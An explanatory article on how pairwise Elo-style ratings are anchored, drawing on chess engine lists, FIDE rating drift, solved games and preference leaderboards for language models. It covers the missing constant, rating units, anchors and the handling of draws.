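# Anchoring pairwise ratings when every rated system is better than its human judges

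## What a rating from pairwise comparisons measures and what it leaves open

A pairwise rating system uses the results of two-sided contests to give each contestant a number. The difference between two contestants' numbers predicts how they would score against each other. The best-known system is the one Arpad Elo designed for chess, which the United States Chess Federation has used since 1960 and the World Chess Federation (FIDE) since 1970. Other sports and people who compare AI systems adopted it later.

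A rating belongs to a rating pool, the set of contestants whose ratings are calculated from the same body of results. Chess programs, or engines, have their own pools. Schüle (2026), in *CEGT*, reported that the engine Stockfish 18 stood at 3612 in February 2026 in the pool maintained by CEGT, a volunteer testing group, with other engines at 3570 and 3566. The main list rested on about 2.1 million games, all between engines. Its ratings therefore can't be compared directly with human ones, such as the 2600 above which Elo's own table of categories placed contenders for the human world championship. Other testers also give the same engine quite different numbers. Stockfish 18 has 3875 on the list of the independent tester Stefan Pohl (2026), while Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, gives 4093 and 3829 for two variants of chess with shuffled starting positions.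 Pohl writes that engine chess has had no human or "realistic" Elo numbers since the engines became superhuman, and calls the figures "Celo", for computer Elo. The meaning of a number like 3600 in a pool without humans depends on what goes into the formula used to calculate it.

### The formula and the missing constant

Ratings customarily come in Elo points. If A has rating $R_A$ and B has rating $R_B$, the usual modern formula for A's expected score is

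$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

where a win counts 1, a draw one half and a loss 0. A lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 64%, a lead of 200 gives 76%, and a lead of 400 gives 91%. An expected score is not quite a chance of winning. In Pohl's match of 3,000 games between Stockfish 18 and Stockfish 19, the older version scored 45.8%, but 65% of the games were draws, so it won only about 13% and lost about 22%. Running the formula backwards turns that score into a gap of about 29 points. Pohl sets Stockfish 19 at 3905 by decision, and Stockfish 18 comes out at 3875.

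Behind the formula stands the Bradley–Terry model. Ernst Zermelo first worked it out for chess in 1928, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it independently in 1952, according to Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*. The model gives each contestant a positive strength $\gamma$ and takes A's chance of beating B to be A's share of their combined strength:

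$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{\gamma_A}{\gamma_A + \gamma_B}$$

The odds on A are then simply $\gamma_A/\gamma_B$. As Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, point out, an Elo rating is this strength on a logarithmic scale, $R = 400 \log_{10} \gamma$, and substituting that into the second formula gives the first. (Elo himself worked mainly with the normal curve instead of this logistic one. In practice the two usually give very similar fits.)

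Now add some constant $c$ to every rating in the pool. The formula uses only the difference, and

$$(R_B + c) - (R_A + c) = R_B - R_A$$

so every expected score stays exactly as it was. In terms of strengths, the addition multiplies every $\gamma$ by the same factor, which cancels. It follows that any record of results is precisely as probable under the shifted ratings as under the original ones. More games do not help, because they narrow the uncertainty about differences and carry no information at all about the constant.

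Suppose A scores 64% against B, B scores 64% against C, and A and C have never met. Each result corresponds to a lead of 100 points, so the ratings of A, B and C could be 200, 100 and 0, or equally 3600, 3500 and 3400. Either way, A is 200 points ahead of C and has a predicted score of 76% against it. The odds give the same figure: 64 to 36 is 1.78 to 1, two such steps multiply to 3.16 to 1, and 3.16 out of 4.16 is 76%. Hamilton and colleagues credit I. J. Good with deriving the whole model in 1955 from the single requirement that odds multiply along a chain.

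The 76% is a forecast, and the actual result between A and C could differ. Suppose they play as many games as each of the other two pairs did, and A scores only 60%. No three ratings reproduce all three results. The best-fitting ratings are about 57, 0 and −57, which imply 58% for each of the neighbouring pairs and 66% for A against C. A rating places each contestant on a single line, so it loses information when one style of play happens to trouble another.

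### Adjusting after each game, or fitting all games at once

There are two ways to get from results to ratings. The one most chess players know adjusts the numbers as results come in. Elo (1978), in *The Rating of Chessplayers, Past and Present*, gives the rule as

$$R_{\text{new}} = R_{\text{old}} + K(W - W_e)$$

where $W$ is the score a player achieved, $W_e$ is the score that the old ratings led one to expect, and $K$ sets how strongly new results count. At the time FIDE used a $K$ of 10 and the American federation 32. With $K = 32$, a player who leads by 100 points gains 11.5 points for a win and loses 20.5 for a defeat.

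The order of the games matters under this rule. If two players start at 1500 and win one game each, again with $K = 32$, the winner of the first game rises to 1516 and the loser falls to 1484. The first winner then loses the second game as the favourite, drops 17.5 points and finishes at 1498.5, three points behind an opponent with the same record. The gap is small here, but the effect persists in large pools. *am-ELO* (2025), a paper on ratings for language models, describes the step-by-step method's results as highly dependent on the order of the comparisons and attributes inconsistent rankings to this.

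The alternative is a batch fit, which takes all recorded results together and looks for the ratings that make them most probable. If $s$ is the score of the first side in a comparison and $E$ its expected score, the fit maximises

$$\sum \left[\, s \log E + (1 - s)\log(1 - E) \,\right]$$

over all comparisons. The sum is the same in any order, so the two players above come out equal. Many engine testers use a program of this kind, Ordo, which Ballicora (2015), in *Ordo*, describes as keeping ratings consistent by calculating them from all results at once.

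The two methods are closely related. Szczecinski (2026), in *New insights into Elo algorithm for practitioners and statisticians*, shows that Elo's rule works towards maximizing the sum above one game at a time, and that the match is exact only for the logistic curve. With steps of fixed size, the ratings never quite settle. Szczecinski examined six years of FIFA's ranking of men's football teams, which uses an Elo rule, and found that the ratings of the vast majority of teams had not converged. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, treat this as a benefit as well as a drawback, since a rating that never settles can track changes in a contestant. A fixed version of an engine or a language model has little change to track, which favours the batch fit.

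Neither method determines the missing constant. Under Elo's rule, with the same $K$ on both sides, the winner gains as many points as the loser loses, so the average of a closed pool stays at its starting value. A batch fit has many equally good solutions that differ only by a constant, and someone has to pick one. Ordo sets the average to 2300 by default. The fitting procedure in *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) subtracts a small penalty for large values, which also centres the values on zero before the conversion to Elo points adds 1500.

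### Zero point, unit and winning criterion

The constant, the first of three things that somebody must fix from outside the results, sets the zero point of the ratings. Elo called the rating scale "an open-ended floating scale". Chess has no reproducible fixed points like the freezing and boiling points of water on the Celsius scale. Elo kept 2000 as the mark of a strong club player because American players were used to it, and he wanted the numbers high enough that no rating would ever go negative. To hold the level in place, a list needs an anchor, meaning a system, a group of systems or an average whose rating the list's keepers fix by decision. The choice of anchor affects every rating on the list but doesn't change the forecasts. Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, list several ways of anchoring, such as fixing one contestant's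 score or making all scores sum to zero.

The unit of a rating is partly a convention. The 400 in the formula means that a 100-point lead corresponds to a 64% score, and a different divisor would stretch or shrink the whole list without changing any forecast. A batch fit usually produces values on the scale of natural logarithms, and multiplying them by $400/\ln 10$, about 174, gives ordinary Elo points. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe multiplying by 400 and adding 1000, and call the step "purely cosmetic". The step doesn't affect predictions, but if the values being multiplied are natural logarithms, a 100-point lead on the resulting scale corresponds to a 56% score, and a reader who assumes the chess convention will overestimate every gap.

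The rest of the unit depends on the test, because how much better an engine must be to earn 100 points varies with the thinking time, the opening positions and the opponents. The two CCRL lists that Banks published, for example, differ by more than a constant shift. Stockfish 18 and an older engine, Dragon 3.3, are both rated 264 points higher on one list than on the other, so the gap between them is 95 points on both. But Clover 9.1 trails Stockfish 18 by 63 points on the first list and 82 on the second, a somewhat larger discrepancy than the stated margins of error would suggest.

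Rating software can also stretch a scale. In *which is more realistic in human terms, ccrl or cegt?*, Kaufman noted that the main CCRL and CEGT lists roughly agreed around 3500, but that engines at the level of strong human amateurs were rated perhaps 200 to 250 points higher on the CCRL list. An engine rated 2200 by CEGT would thus be rated 2400 or a little more by CCRL, so it would be 1300 points below a 3500 engine on the CEGT list and 1100 or a little less on the CCRL list. Kaufman attributed the difference to the two groups' rating programs. Whatever the cause, two scales that agree at one point may still disagree elsewhere.

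The winning criterion is whatever decides which side won a comparison. In chess, the rules decide. Counting a draw as exactly half a win is a convention, but nobody has to judge the quality of play. In Pohl's tests, a referee program lets most games run until checkmate or a draw under the rules. It stops a game early only when five pieces remain, because exhaustive tables already contain the correct result of every such position. The referee can therefore record the outcome of a game between two engines rated 3900 without error, even if it plays chess very badly.

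### When a judge decides who won

No rule decides who wins a conversation, so rating language models by the same method requires a judge. A leaderboard shows the judge, who may be a person or another AI model, two responses to the same prompt and asks which is better. It records the choice as a win for the system that wrote the preferred response, commonly counts a tie as half a win for each side, and runs the same batch fit on the results. Chatbot Arena, the best-known leaderboard of this kind, collected over two million human votes on more than 150 models in its first year, according to Ameli and colleagues. A 100-point lead there has the same arithmetical meaning as in chess, except that it forecasts how often voters will prefer one system's responses on the sort of prompts they bring.

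A reward model applies the idea to single responses. Developers train it on preference comparisons to score each response, so that the one the judge preferred tends to score higher. They then use the scores to select among responses or to train another model, without going back to the judge each time. Some newer reward models instead pick the better of two responses directly. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained a large judge of this type on about 21,000 pairs of stories from Reddit, using readers' votes to determine which story was better, and then used its verdicts to train smaller judges. The smaller judges supplied the preferences for training story-writing models, which the researchers rated separately under each judge. They warn that equal Elo ratings under two judges do not mean that the judges agree about the responses. In one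 run, a writing model trained with a smaller judge rose to an Elo rating of 803 under the large judge, then fell to 501 as training continued. The large judge is itself only a stand-in for readers, whose votes it matched on 79% of the story pairs held back for testing.

Surpassing people therefore affects the ratings of chess engines and language models differently. When human players dropped out of the engine pools, the ratings lost their human anchor, and a figure like 3612 became hard to relate to a club player's rating. The order of the engines and the gaps between them were still sound, because the rules of chess still decided who won. On a preference leaderboard, humans have always been the judges, not the players. A judge who cannot follow either of two proofs can still pick one, perhaps the longer or the more confident, and fitting the rating model to a few thousand such picks will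 produce ratings with narrow margins of error. Changing the anchor or unit does not fix this, because the criterion for winning is itself in doubt.

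## How chess engine lists set their level without human players

The Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF) has published a rating list of chess programs since 1984. Göran Grottling worked out the first edition with a pocket calculator, using Elo's table to convert percentage scores into rating differences. The scores came from games between computers, so they gave only the differences between programs. To set the list's overall level, SSDF at first also used tournament games between computers and rated Swedish players. Grottling told Mally (1990), in *Interview mit dem Interviewer*, that games between computers were only a substitute for games against people, because nobody could arrange enough of those. Many chess players were already objecting to computers in their tournaments.

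### The Swedish corrections

SSDF soon had to correct the level, always downwards. The Chessprogramming wiki's *SSDF* lists corrections of 49 points in 1985 and 23 more soon afterwards, 17 to 22 in 1986, about 3 in 1987, about 18 in 1988 and about 70 in 1989, for a total of roughly 180 points in five years. Grottling offered two explanations. The first was that the 1984 level may have been too high. The second was that players had got used to computers, so a machine could no longer earn as high a rating against them as in 1984. For this second reason, SSDF at some points discarded its older games against humans. If the second explanation is right, human opponents are an unreliable anchor, because an unchanged machine gets worse results against them over time.

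SSDF left the level of its list unchanged for nine years from the summer of 1991. The level was based on 337 tournament games that computers had played against Swedish players between 1987 and 1991. Newer programs got their ratings from games against older programs, in a chain going back to the machines that had played people. In a set of questions and answers from about 1995, SSDF was confident that a computer with enough games against Swedish humans would end up close to its listed rating. (Sweden had its own rating scale, and SSDF estimated that American ratings were about 150 points higher.) Laight (1999), in *Chess Tiger*, was still quoting this assurance in December 1999, when the program Chess Tiger was rated 2696 on the list and only eleven people in the world had a higher FIDE rating. Robert Hyatt, a chess programmer, had objected in the same discussion that monkeys who played only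 other monkeys could also reach 2800.

Eight months later SSDF lowered the whole list by 100 points. Its chairman, Thoralf Karlsson, explained in a statement reprinted in Sonas's *Physical Strength and Chess Expertise* (2003) that the best programs weren't achieving the human ratings that the list seemed to predict. SSDF based the new level on 115 games between computers and people. Most of the games were against players well below the top, and the average FIDE rating of the humans was under 2400. SSDF also had to make assumptions about hardware, because the programs in those games often ran on different machines from its own. If the opponents are well matched and about 30% of the games are draws, a sample of 115 games has a margin of error of roughly 50 points either way, about half the size of the correction.

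Karlsson thought it would most likely remain unknown how well the two kinds of rating matched for individual programs, because "So many games against humans will never be played." On the same assumptions as before, it takes about 800 games to measure one program's rating against people to within 20 points. SSDF's printed list of early 1995 had 59 computers, so measuring them all would take some 48,000 games against people. In eleven years the association had recorded 41,088 games in all, nearly all of them between machines.

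The correction of 2000 lowered every rating by the same amount but did not rescale the differences between them. Sonas argued that the list was too high again by 2003. Its top programs were rated about 200 points above those of three years earlier, but computers' performance against people had risen by only 62 points from 1998–2000 to 2001–2003. If gains in engine games overstate gains against people, no single subtraction can keep the list accurate, because the error grows with each new generation of programs.

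### Inherited levels and fixed engines

The two large volunteer lists, CCRL and CEGT, both began in 2005, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Engine Rating Lists*. They took their levels from existing engine lists. In June 2010, in *Question to the members of the ranking lists*, Neuhäusler asked the keepers of five lists how they had chosen their starting values. Neuhäusler had found no hint on CCRL's site and only an unexplained 2761 on CEGT's.

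Graham Banks replied for CCRL that the group had calibrated its list to 14 engines from the SSDF list of 24 November 2006. Banks didn't say whether CCRL had matched only the average of the fourteen, which would fix the zero point, or had adjusted the spread as well. Either way, CCRL's list contains no human games, and its level goes back through SSDF to those 115 games of the late 1990s. The blitz list by CCRL (2026) is based on nearly two million games and rates the top engine at 3792. Its heading gives the rating program, the hardware standard and the opening book but no anchor. It is therefore unclear whether the fourteen engines still set the level, especially since CCRL changed its calculation in January 2024. Vanthoor (2024), in *CCRL rating list*, noticed that change when many engines lost about 120 points.

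CEGT anchored its list to a single engine, but in 2010 its readers had to ask on a forum to find out which one. Werner Schüle answered that, "as far as I know", the list was based on Shredder 9.1 at 2750, under an older agreement between rating lists. The list's starting value, 2762 by then, was whatever number gave Shredder a rating of 2750.

Two newer lists of the time, IPON and SWCR, fixed Shredder 12 at 2800. Their keepers didn't want any engine rated above 3000 because that seemed unrealistic to them, and they had heard a German grandmaster estimate that Rybka 3, a stronger engine, played at about 2900. On SWCR's 64-bit list, Shredder then did very badly in its first 600 games. Because the fit held Shredder at 2800, its bad luck raised the other engines' ratings. SWCR switched its anchor to another engine, Sjeng, at 2655, and later switched back.

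### Old engines and standard conditions

After 2000, the level of the SSDF list depended on its archive of old games. By early 1995 SSDF had taken 68 old computers off the printed list to save space, but it still counted their games in the calculation and valued the stability they gave. An old program on old hardware is about as close as chess comes to a physical standard, because it will play next year exactly as it plays now. *The SSDF rating list, 2020-07, in memoriam Tony Hedlund* (Sandin and Haworth, 2020) rates Stockfish 11 on an eight-core PC at 3558 and a Mephisto London chess computer with a 12 MHz processor at 2006. By the usual formula, the Mephisto would score about one point in 7,600 games against Stockfish. Nobody would test that directly, and SSDF considers matches between systems more than 400 rating points apart meaningless. The 1,552-point gap is a sum of many smaller gaps,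 with Stockfish's opponents averaging 3354 and the Mephisto's averaging 1983.

The archive is useful only if each rated system stays the same, and a chess engine's strength also depends on its hardware and thinking time. SSDF therefore rates a program together with its machine. In its 2020 list, Stockfish 9 is rated 3484 on the newer of two test computers and 3444 on the older. SSDF plays all games on its main list at 40 moves in two hours because ordinary human ratings were based on that slow tournament rate. CCRL's testers use many different computers, so they adjust the thinking time instead. CCRL explains that they run a standard benchmark with Stockfish 10, compare the result with that of an Intel i7-4770K, and scale the time to match, so an engine on a machine twice as fast gets about half the time.

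An engine's rating can also depend on its opening book. CCRL starts its games from a general book of up to 12 moves, so that no engine benefits from its own preparation. SSDF lets each program use its own book. *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05* (2023) gives Rebel 16.2 a rating of 3544, but some of those points may be due to the opening specialist Jeroen Noomen, who made the book the program used. In the 1990s SSDF also worried about "killer libraries", books with lines prepared against particular rivals, so it tested each program against many opponents, including old ones that the programmer had probably never been able to get hold of.

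Standard conditions keep the unit steady and make results repeatable, but they don't set a zero point. For example, Stockfish 17.1 was rated 3792 on CCRL's blitz list in May 2026, and 4080 on the list for shuffled starting positions that CCRL (2025) published the previous autumn.

### What Ordo allows a list keeper to fix

The batch-fitting program Ordo offers most of these anchoring choices as options. Its developer, Ballicora, posted the full set as michiguel in a forum thread with drj4759, *Ordo 1.0.9 (new features for testers)*.

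The default is to hold the pool's average rating fixed. This assumes that the pool's average strength stays the same, which is reasonable for one tournament but wrong for a list that keeps adding better engines. Suppose three engines are rated 2200, 2300 and 2400, and a newcomer is 300 points better than the best of them. If the average is held at 2300, the newcomer enters at 2600 and the other three drop to 2100, 2200 and 2300, although none of their results has changed.

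With a single anchor, the program first fits all the differences and then shifts the whole list. If $\hat R_i$ is the fitted value for engine $i$ and $R^*$ is the rating chosen for the anchor, the published rating is

$$R_i = \hat R_i + (R^* - \hat R_{\text{anchor}})$$

The private list SCCT (2021) fixes Shredder 13 at 3275, so new engines no longer push down the ratings of old ones. This method assumes that the anchor is the same system in every edition and has played enough games for its position to be reliable. Shredder 13 scored 45.9% in 440 games on the SCCT list. If it had scored two percentage points more, which could easily happen by chance, every other engine would have been rated about 14 points lower. Ordo normally gives margins of error relative to the anchor, which hides the anchor's uncertainty because its own margin is zero by definition. Ordo can also give margins relative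 to the pool average.

Fixing several anchors assumes more than fixing one. A single fixed rating sets only the constant, which the results cannot determine, but a second also sets a rating difference, which the results can help estimate. Suppose a tester fixes A at 2800 and B at 2700, and a new engine C scores 50% in equally long matches against both. C's results suggest that A and B are equally strong, but the program still has to place C at 2750, which predicts scores of 43% against A and 57% against B. Fixing several anchors therefore carries over the unit of the list they came from as well as its level, and assumes that the old gaps still hold under the new test conditions.

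Loose anchors are a compromise. The tester gives each anchor a rating $a_k$ and an uncertainty $\sigma_k$, and the games can pull the anchor away from its stated value. The usual way to use such numbers in a batch fit is to subtract a penalty from the quantity to be maximised:

$$\sum \left[\, s \log E + (1 - s)\log(1 - E) \,\right] - \sum_k \frac{(R_k - a_k)^2}{2\sigma_k^2}$$

If the games and the other anchors together put an engine at 2760 with a standard error of 20, and its own anchor value is 2700 with an uncertainty of 20, the two estimates get equal weight and the engine ends up at 2730. If the games have brought the standard error down to 10, it ends up at 2748. This method relies on the weak assumption that the anchors' errors are independent. When the whole SSDF list was 100 points too high in early 2000, a tester could have taken twenty loose anchors from it, each with a modest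 uncertainty, and all of them would have been too high by the same 100 points.

A separate option in Ordo sets the rating unit by specifying how many points of difference correspond to a score of 76%. The default is 202, while the usual formula gives 200. None of these settings can place an engine on the same scale as the anchor if no chain of games connects the two, and Ordo warns about such separate groups.

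### Routes back to human ratings

Some testers still try to estimate what an engine rating would mean among people. Adding a constant to every rating is not enough for this, because the size of a rating point differs too. Grottling discussed two estimates of the difference in 1990. Enrique Irazoqui, a former editor of *Computer Chess Reports*, believed that games between computers doubled the true rating gaps. Larry Kaufman, then the magazine's editor and later co-author of the engine Komodo, put the factor at 1.25. Grottling found no sign of doubling in SSDF's results, but suspected that there was a real effect smaller than Kaufman's estimate. Twenty years later, in Neuhäusler's thread, Kaufman proposed choosing a level at which an engine list seems right in human terms and moving every rating a quarter of the way towards it. The explanation offered was that an advantage matters more between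 similar players. For example, doubling the speed of one of two otherwise identical programs decides most games between them, but helps much less against an opponent that thinks differently.

Kaufman placed the right level for CEGT somewhere between 2700 and 2800. If that level is 2750, Stockfish 18's CEGT rating of 3612 in February 2026 becomes about 3400, or about 3180 with Irazoqui's factor. Both figures are long extrapolations, because the evidence for either factor comes from programs that people could still play on roughly equal terms.

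The Computer Chess Index (2026) has collected newer data. It rates engines in controlled matches and also runs some of them as bots on Lichess, a popular site for online chess, so that the same program has a rating in both places. For the 13 bots in its table of May 2026, the index gives the approximation

$$\text{Lichess} \approx \frac{\text{index}}{1.8225} + 987$$

so 100 points on the index are worth about 55 on Lichess. Individual bots stray a long way from the line. In blitz, the formula gives the engine Zeppelin 1.4.0 a Lichess rating of 2203, and its actual rating is 1961. In bullet, the fastest kind of game, Sykora should have 2298 and has 2517. Sykora is also 91 points below the engine Anodos on the bullet index and 210 points above it on Lichess. Two bots that run the same version of Reckless, but that the index puts 214 points apart, have practically the same Lichess bullet rating,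 2748 and 2741, with the supposedly weaker one ahead. A program that moves at random has 0 on the index and should therefore have 987 on Lichess, but its ratings there are 662 and 446.

A straight line evidently can't fit all of this, and the index has not adopted the formula as a calibration. The table doesn't show how many of the games were against people, and a bot that mostly plays other bots is a poor link to human players. Comparing a Lichess rating with a FIDE rating would also require another conversion.

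Testers can also use weakened engines that have played people. Chess.com has given each of the Komodo engine's playing levels a blitz rating from games against the site's users, roughly 700 plus 100 for every level. Picado and Kaufman (2019), in *CCRL scaling versus human player*, discuss how a tester can match an unknown engine against the Komodo level nearest to it in strength and estimate its human rating from the result. Kaufman advised against using the top few levels, because people cheat there by consulting engines, which lowers Komodo's rating. Level 19 should have about 2600 by that rule of thumb, but Kaufman estimated 2850 from its results against grandmasters. Even at levels unaffected by cheating, the match shows how an engine does against a weakened Komodo, which may not make the same mistakes as a person with the same rating.

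Games against humans can't rate a full-strength engine precisely, because the humans score too few points. Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best blitz players in the world, scored one point in about 20 games against level 20, which is Komodo at full strength. A score of 5% corresponds to a gap of 511 points, so Kaufman estimated the level at about 3400 in FIDE blitz terms. One more draw for Nakamura would have cut the gap to 436 points, and one fewer would have raised it to 636. If he had lost every game, the results would have set no upper limit on Komodo's rating.

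A handicap brings the scores closer to 50%, where games are informative. If the engine gives up a pawn or a piece, or has less time, a grandmaster has a real chance. These games give the handicapped engine a rating on the human scale. Rating the engine at full strength then requires adding the handicap's value in rating points. That value depends on the players' strength, since a pawn that hardly matters between beginners can decide a game between masters. At the engine's level, only handicap games between engines can measure it, so the correction is in engine rating points, the unit that the human games were supposed to replace.

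Some handicaps are also easy to overlook. When Deep Fritz beat the world champion Vladimir Kramnik in a 2006 match, Kramnik could see the engine's opening book during the game and had practiced for months against a copy of the program. Kaufman complained that nobody had acknowledged it as a handicap match. A tester who treated the match as an ordinary one would rate the engine too low.

### Anchors that need no humans

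A list can also give up the human scale and look for fixed points that anyone can reproduce. The Computer Chess Index, for example, has a program that plays random moves at 0. Anyone can write such a program, and its strength never changes. Its drawback is that it is rated far below everything else. The next lowest entries in the table are around 1,400, and an engine that wins practically every game against the random mover could be either 1,000 or 1,500 points ahead of it.

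Computer Go servers, where programs play one another around the clock, have used an anchor closer in strength to the programs being rated. A program such as GNU Go runs at a fixed setting and keeps a fixed rating while the other ratings change. In a closed pool, only games against the anchor can change the average rating, because its opponents gain or lose points while its own rating stays the same. If the other programs are rated too low relative to the anchor, they score better against it than expected and gain points until their ratings match their results. This works as long as the anchor still wins some games. Once the other programs are far stronger, it has the same problem as the random mover.

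In a solved game, ratings can be anchored to perfect play. Neumann and Gros trained 1,326 agents to play Connect Four, which a computer can play perfectly. The agents' ratings rose steadily with the size of their neural networks and then levelled off. To find out whether the game or the training had set this limit, the researchers matched each agent against a perfect player built from a solver. The ratings levelled off where agents came within 10 points of that player, which means an expected score of about 48.6% against it. A rating measured from perfect play keeps its meaning when new players join the pool. Ratings in small-board Hex can be anchored the same way, because solvers can work out perfect play there too. In both games the first player can force a win, so two perfect players who take turns starting score 50% each.

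The anchor is less firm in Pentago, the other game in the study. The benchmark there was the best agent the researchers had trained, given ten times as much search per move and a four-terabyte database that made all its moves before the eighteenth optimal. It could still make mistakes later in the game, and its distance from perfection is unknown, so it can serve as a strong anchor but doesn't mark the top of the scale.

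Chess has no comparable solver for a whole game. Exhaustive tables give the correct result only when few pieces remain (up to six in CCRL's tests), and a game begins with 32. The top engines now draw most of their games, and Reckless 0.9.0 drew 89.9% of those on CCRL's blitz list. These draws don't establish that the engines are close to perfect, because two engines with the same blind spot would also draw. In Connect Four, the plateau could be interpreted only with the solver.

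Even a complete solution of chess might not give perfect play a single rating. If chess is a draw with best play, as most experts believe, many different moves preserve the draw in a typical position, and some are harder for a weaker opponent to answer. Two perfect players would then draw with each other but could score differently against the rest of the pool, so a list would have to name one particular perfect program as its anchor. In positions covered by the endgame tables, a tester can count how often an engine throws away a win or a draw. This requires no opponent or human judge, but it measures only how the engine plays when few pieces remain.

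## Why a rating changes when the engine does not

Even under standard conditions, an unchanged engine's rating can move by a hundred points between two editions of a list, and the gap between two unchanged engines can grow or shrink. Both are examples of drift, which is a change in a rating, or in what a rating number means, without a change in the rated system.

### A moving average

The simplest cause is that Ordo keeps the pool's average rating fixed by default. If a list holds its average at 3000 and contains engines rated 2900, 3000 and 3100, adding an engine 300 points stronger than the middle one lowers all three old ratings by 75 points, and the new engine enters at 3225. If the list instead fixes the middle engine at 3000, the old ratings do not change and the new engine enters at 3300.

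In general, a newcomer $d$ points above the average of $n$ engines lowers every rating by $d/(n+1)$. With 1,000 engines in the pool, the drop in this example would be 0.3 points, too small to notice. But most new engines are better than the old average, so the drops add up. If a list doubles in size by adding engines that average 300 points stronger than the originals, each original engine loses 150 points. Removing weak engines has the same effect. Deleting the engine rated 2900 from the three-engine list lowers the other two by 50 points.

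### Players who come and go

In human chess, by contrast, FIDE adjusts ratings as results come in, so a player who improves gains points mostly at other players' expense. *Are antichess ratings deflating?*, by plentifulnoodles, gives an extreme example. A player rated 1200 becomes as good as an opponent rated 2400, and the two then play each other many times. Both ratings end up at 1800. The total is still 3600, but the opponent has lost 600 points without playing any worse. If the improved player then retires, those 600 points leave the pool for good.

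A better test for drift than a falling average is whether players score what their ratings predict, because the average can also fall without drift when beginners join with accurate ratings. *Compression and Calculation Improvements* (Sonas, 2024) makes this comparison for five years of FIDE tournament games. Players with a 200-point lead should have scored 76%, but they scored 68%, which corresponds to a lead of about 130 points. Between ratings of 1000 and 2000, the differences in actual performance were about 60% of the published rating differences. The meaning of a large gap also changed over time. Players rated from 2400 to 2799 who led by at least 412 points scored more than 95% in 2010 and 2011, but 92.1% in 2022 and 2023.

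Sonas blames the ratings that FIDE gave to newcomers. From 2010 to 2013, 46% of first ratings were between 1600 and 1899. Newcomers who started very low tended to gain points at once, which roughly offset the points that those who started very high tended to lose. In later years the most common first ratings were between 1000 and 1199, and these players gained the most in their first games. They took the points from established opponents, who became slightly underrated and then took points from others. From 2010 onwards, the number of players rated 2200 or higher stayed between 20,000 and 21,000 while the full list grew enormously. Sonas found it hard to believe that almost none of the many young newcomers had become masters in that time.

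Some of the shortfall would appear even in a pool that nobody joined or left. Ratings that change after every event fluctuate around their proper values, so when two players are listed 200 points apart, the favourite has often just had a lucky run. Favourites with that lead therefore score less than the predicted 76% on average. Szczecinski shows that because of this noise, predictions need a different scale from the one used in the updates, and gives formulas for the correction. But noise of a constant size can't explain why the shortfall kept growing, so newcomers probably account for much of it.

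On 1 March 2024, FIDE raised every rating below 2000 once, by

$$0.40 \times (2000 - R)$$

FIDE raised a rating of 1000 to 1400 and a rating of 1500 to 1700, although the players had played no new games. Players rated 2000 or above kept their ratings. The adjustment affected 350,000 players, according to Chess.com's report *FIDE Scraps 400-Point Rule For 2650+ Players, 'Triggered By Nakamura'* (2025). It changed the unit in the lower part of the scale, since the gap between 1000 and 2000 shrank from 1,000 points to 600.

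FIDE also raised the lowest possible rating to 1400 and began adding two imaginary draws against opponents rated 1800 to each newcomer's results. Someone who scores one point in five games against opponents rated 1500 would previously have started at about 1260. With the imaginary draws, the score becomes two points out of seven against an average of 1586, which gives a first rating of about 1427. Much like Ordo's loose anchors, the two draws strongly affect a rating based on five games but only slightly affect one based on fifty.

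In Sonas's simulations, the increase removed about two-thirds of the shortfall. It is harder to tell whether the drift has since stopped. *FIDE Ratings Revisited* (vladchess, 2025) reported that the average rating fell by about one point a month between March 2024 and June 2025, while around 3,500 new players joined each month. This could be renewed drift, but a steady supply of weak, accurately rated new players would produce the same decline.

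Engine lists can avoid nearly all of this by treating each version of an engine as a separate entrant and fitting all the games at once. Stockfish 11 can't improve, and Stockfish 12 can reach its own level without taking points from it. The problem with human ratings returns if a developer updates a program without changing its name, for example on a server where bots play around the clock. As the bot improves, it takes points from its old opponents, whose ratings fall even if they play as well as before.

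### How BayesElo treats draws

Even with a fixed anchor and frozen engines, ratings can move when a list changes its treatment of draws. Ordo counts a draw as half a win. CCRL uses another program, BayesElo, which has separate formulas for wins, draws and losses. Calignano and Pihlajisto, in *SPRT.cpp*, a file of code for testing game programs, write them out. If A leads B by $\Delta$ points, and neither side benefits from moving first, then

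$$P(\text{win}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(D-\Delta)/400}} \qquad P(\text{loss}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(D+\Delta)/400}}$$

and the rest of the probability goes to draws. The draw parameter $D$ sets how common draws are. Coulom, in *Bayesian Elo Rating*, explains that the default values came from 29,610 games in one series of engine tournaments. The default $D$ is 97.3, which implies that two equal engines draw 27% of their games.

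Suppose A wins 8% of a long match against B, draws 90% and loses 2%. By ordinary scoring A has 53%, which gives a lead of about 21 points. BayesElo with its default parameter gives A about 15. The reason is an identity that Michel, in *1 draw=1 win + 1 loss (always!)*, posted on the computer chess forum TalkChess:

$$P(\text{draw}) = \left(10^{D/200} - 1\right) \times P(\text{win}) \times P(\text{loss})$$

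The first factor doesn't contain the ratings. In the fit, one draw therefore has exactly the same effect as one win and one loss together, whereas in ordinary scoring it takes two draws to match a win and a loss. For every hundred games, the 90 draws enter the calculation as 90 wins and 90 losses. Together with the real wins and losses, that makes 98 against 92, and the best-fitting lead is the one that satisfies

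$$0.98\,(1 - P(\text{win})) = 0.92\,(1 - P(\text{loss}))$$

For $D = 97.3$ the solution is 15.1 points.

BayesElo then multiplies all its ratings by a factor that depends on $D$:

$$\frac{4x}{(1+x)^2}, \qquad x = 10^{-D/400}$$

In *Ordo vs. Bayeselo* (2012), several testers worked out that this factor makes the program's curve of expected scores as steep as the usual one for evenly matched players. The rescaling brings the lead down to 14.0 with the default parameter. With other values of $D$, the same match gives quite different leads:

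| Draw parameter | Draws expected between equals | Lead before rescaling | Lead after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97.3 (the default) | 27% | 15.1 | 14.0 |
| 194 (CCRL's estimate in 2024) | 51% | 22.2 | 16.5 |
| 550 (the best fit to this match) | 92% | 126 | 19.5 |

Rescaling removes most of the variation. The lead approaches the ordinary 21 points as the parameter approaches the actual frequency of draws.

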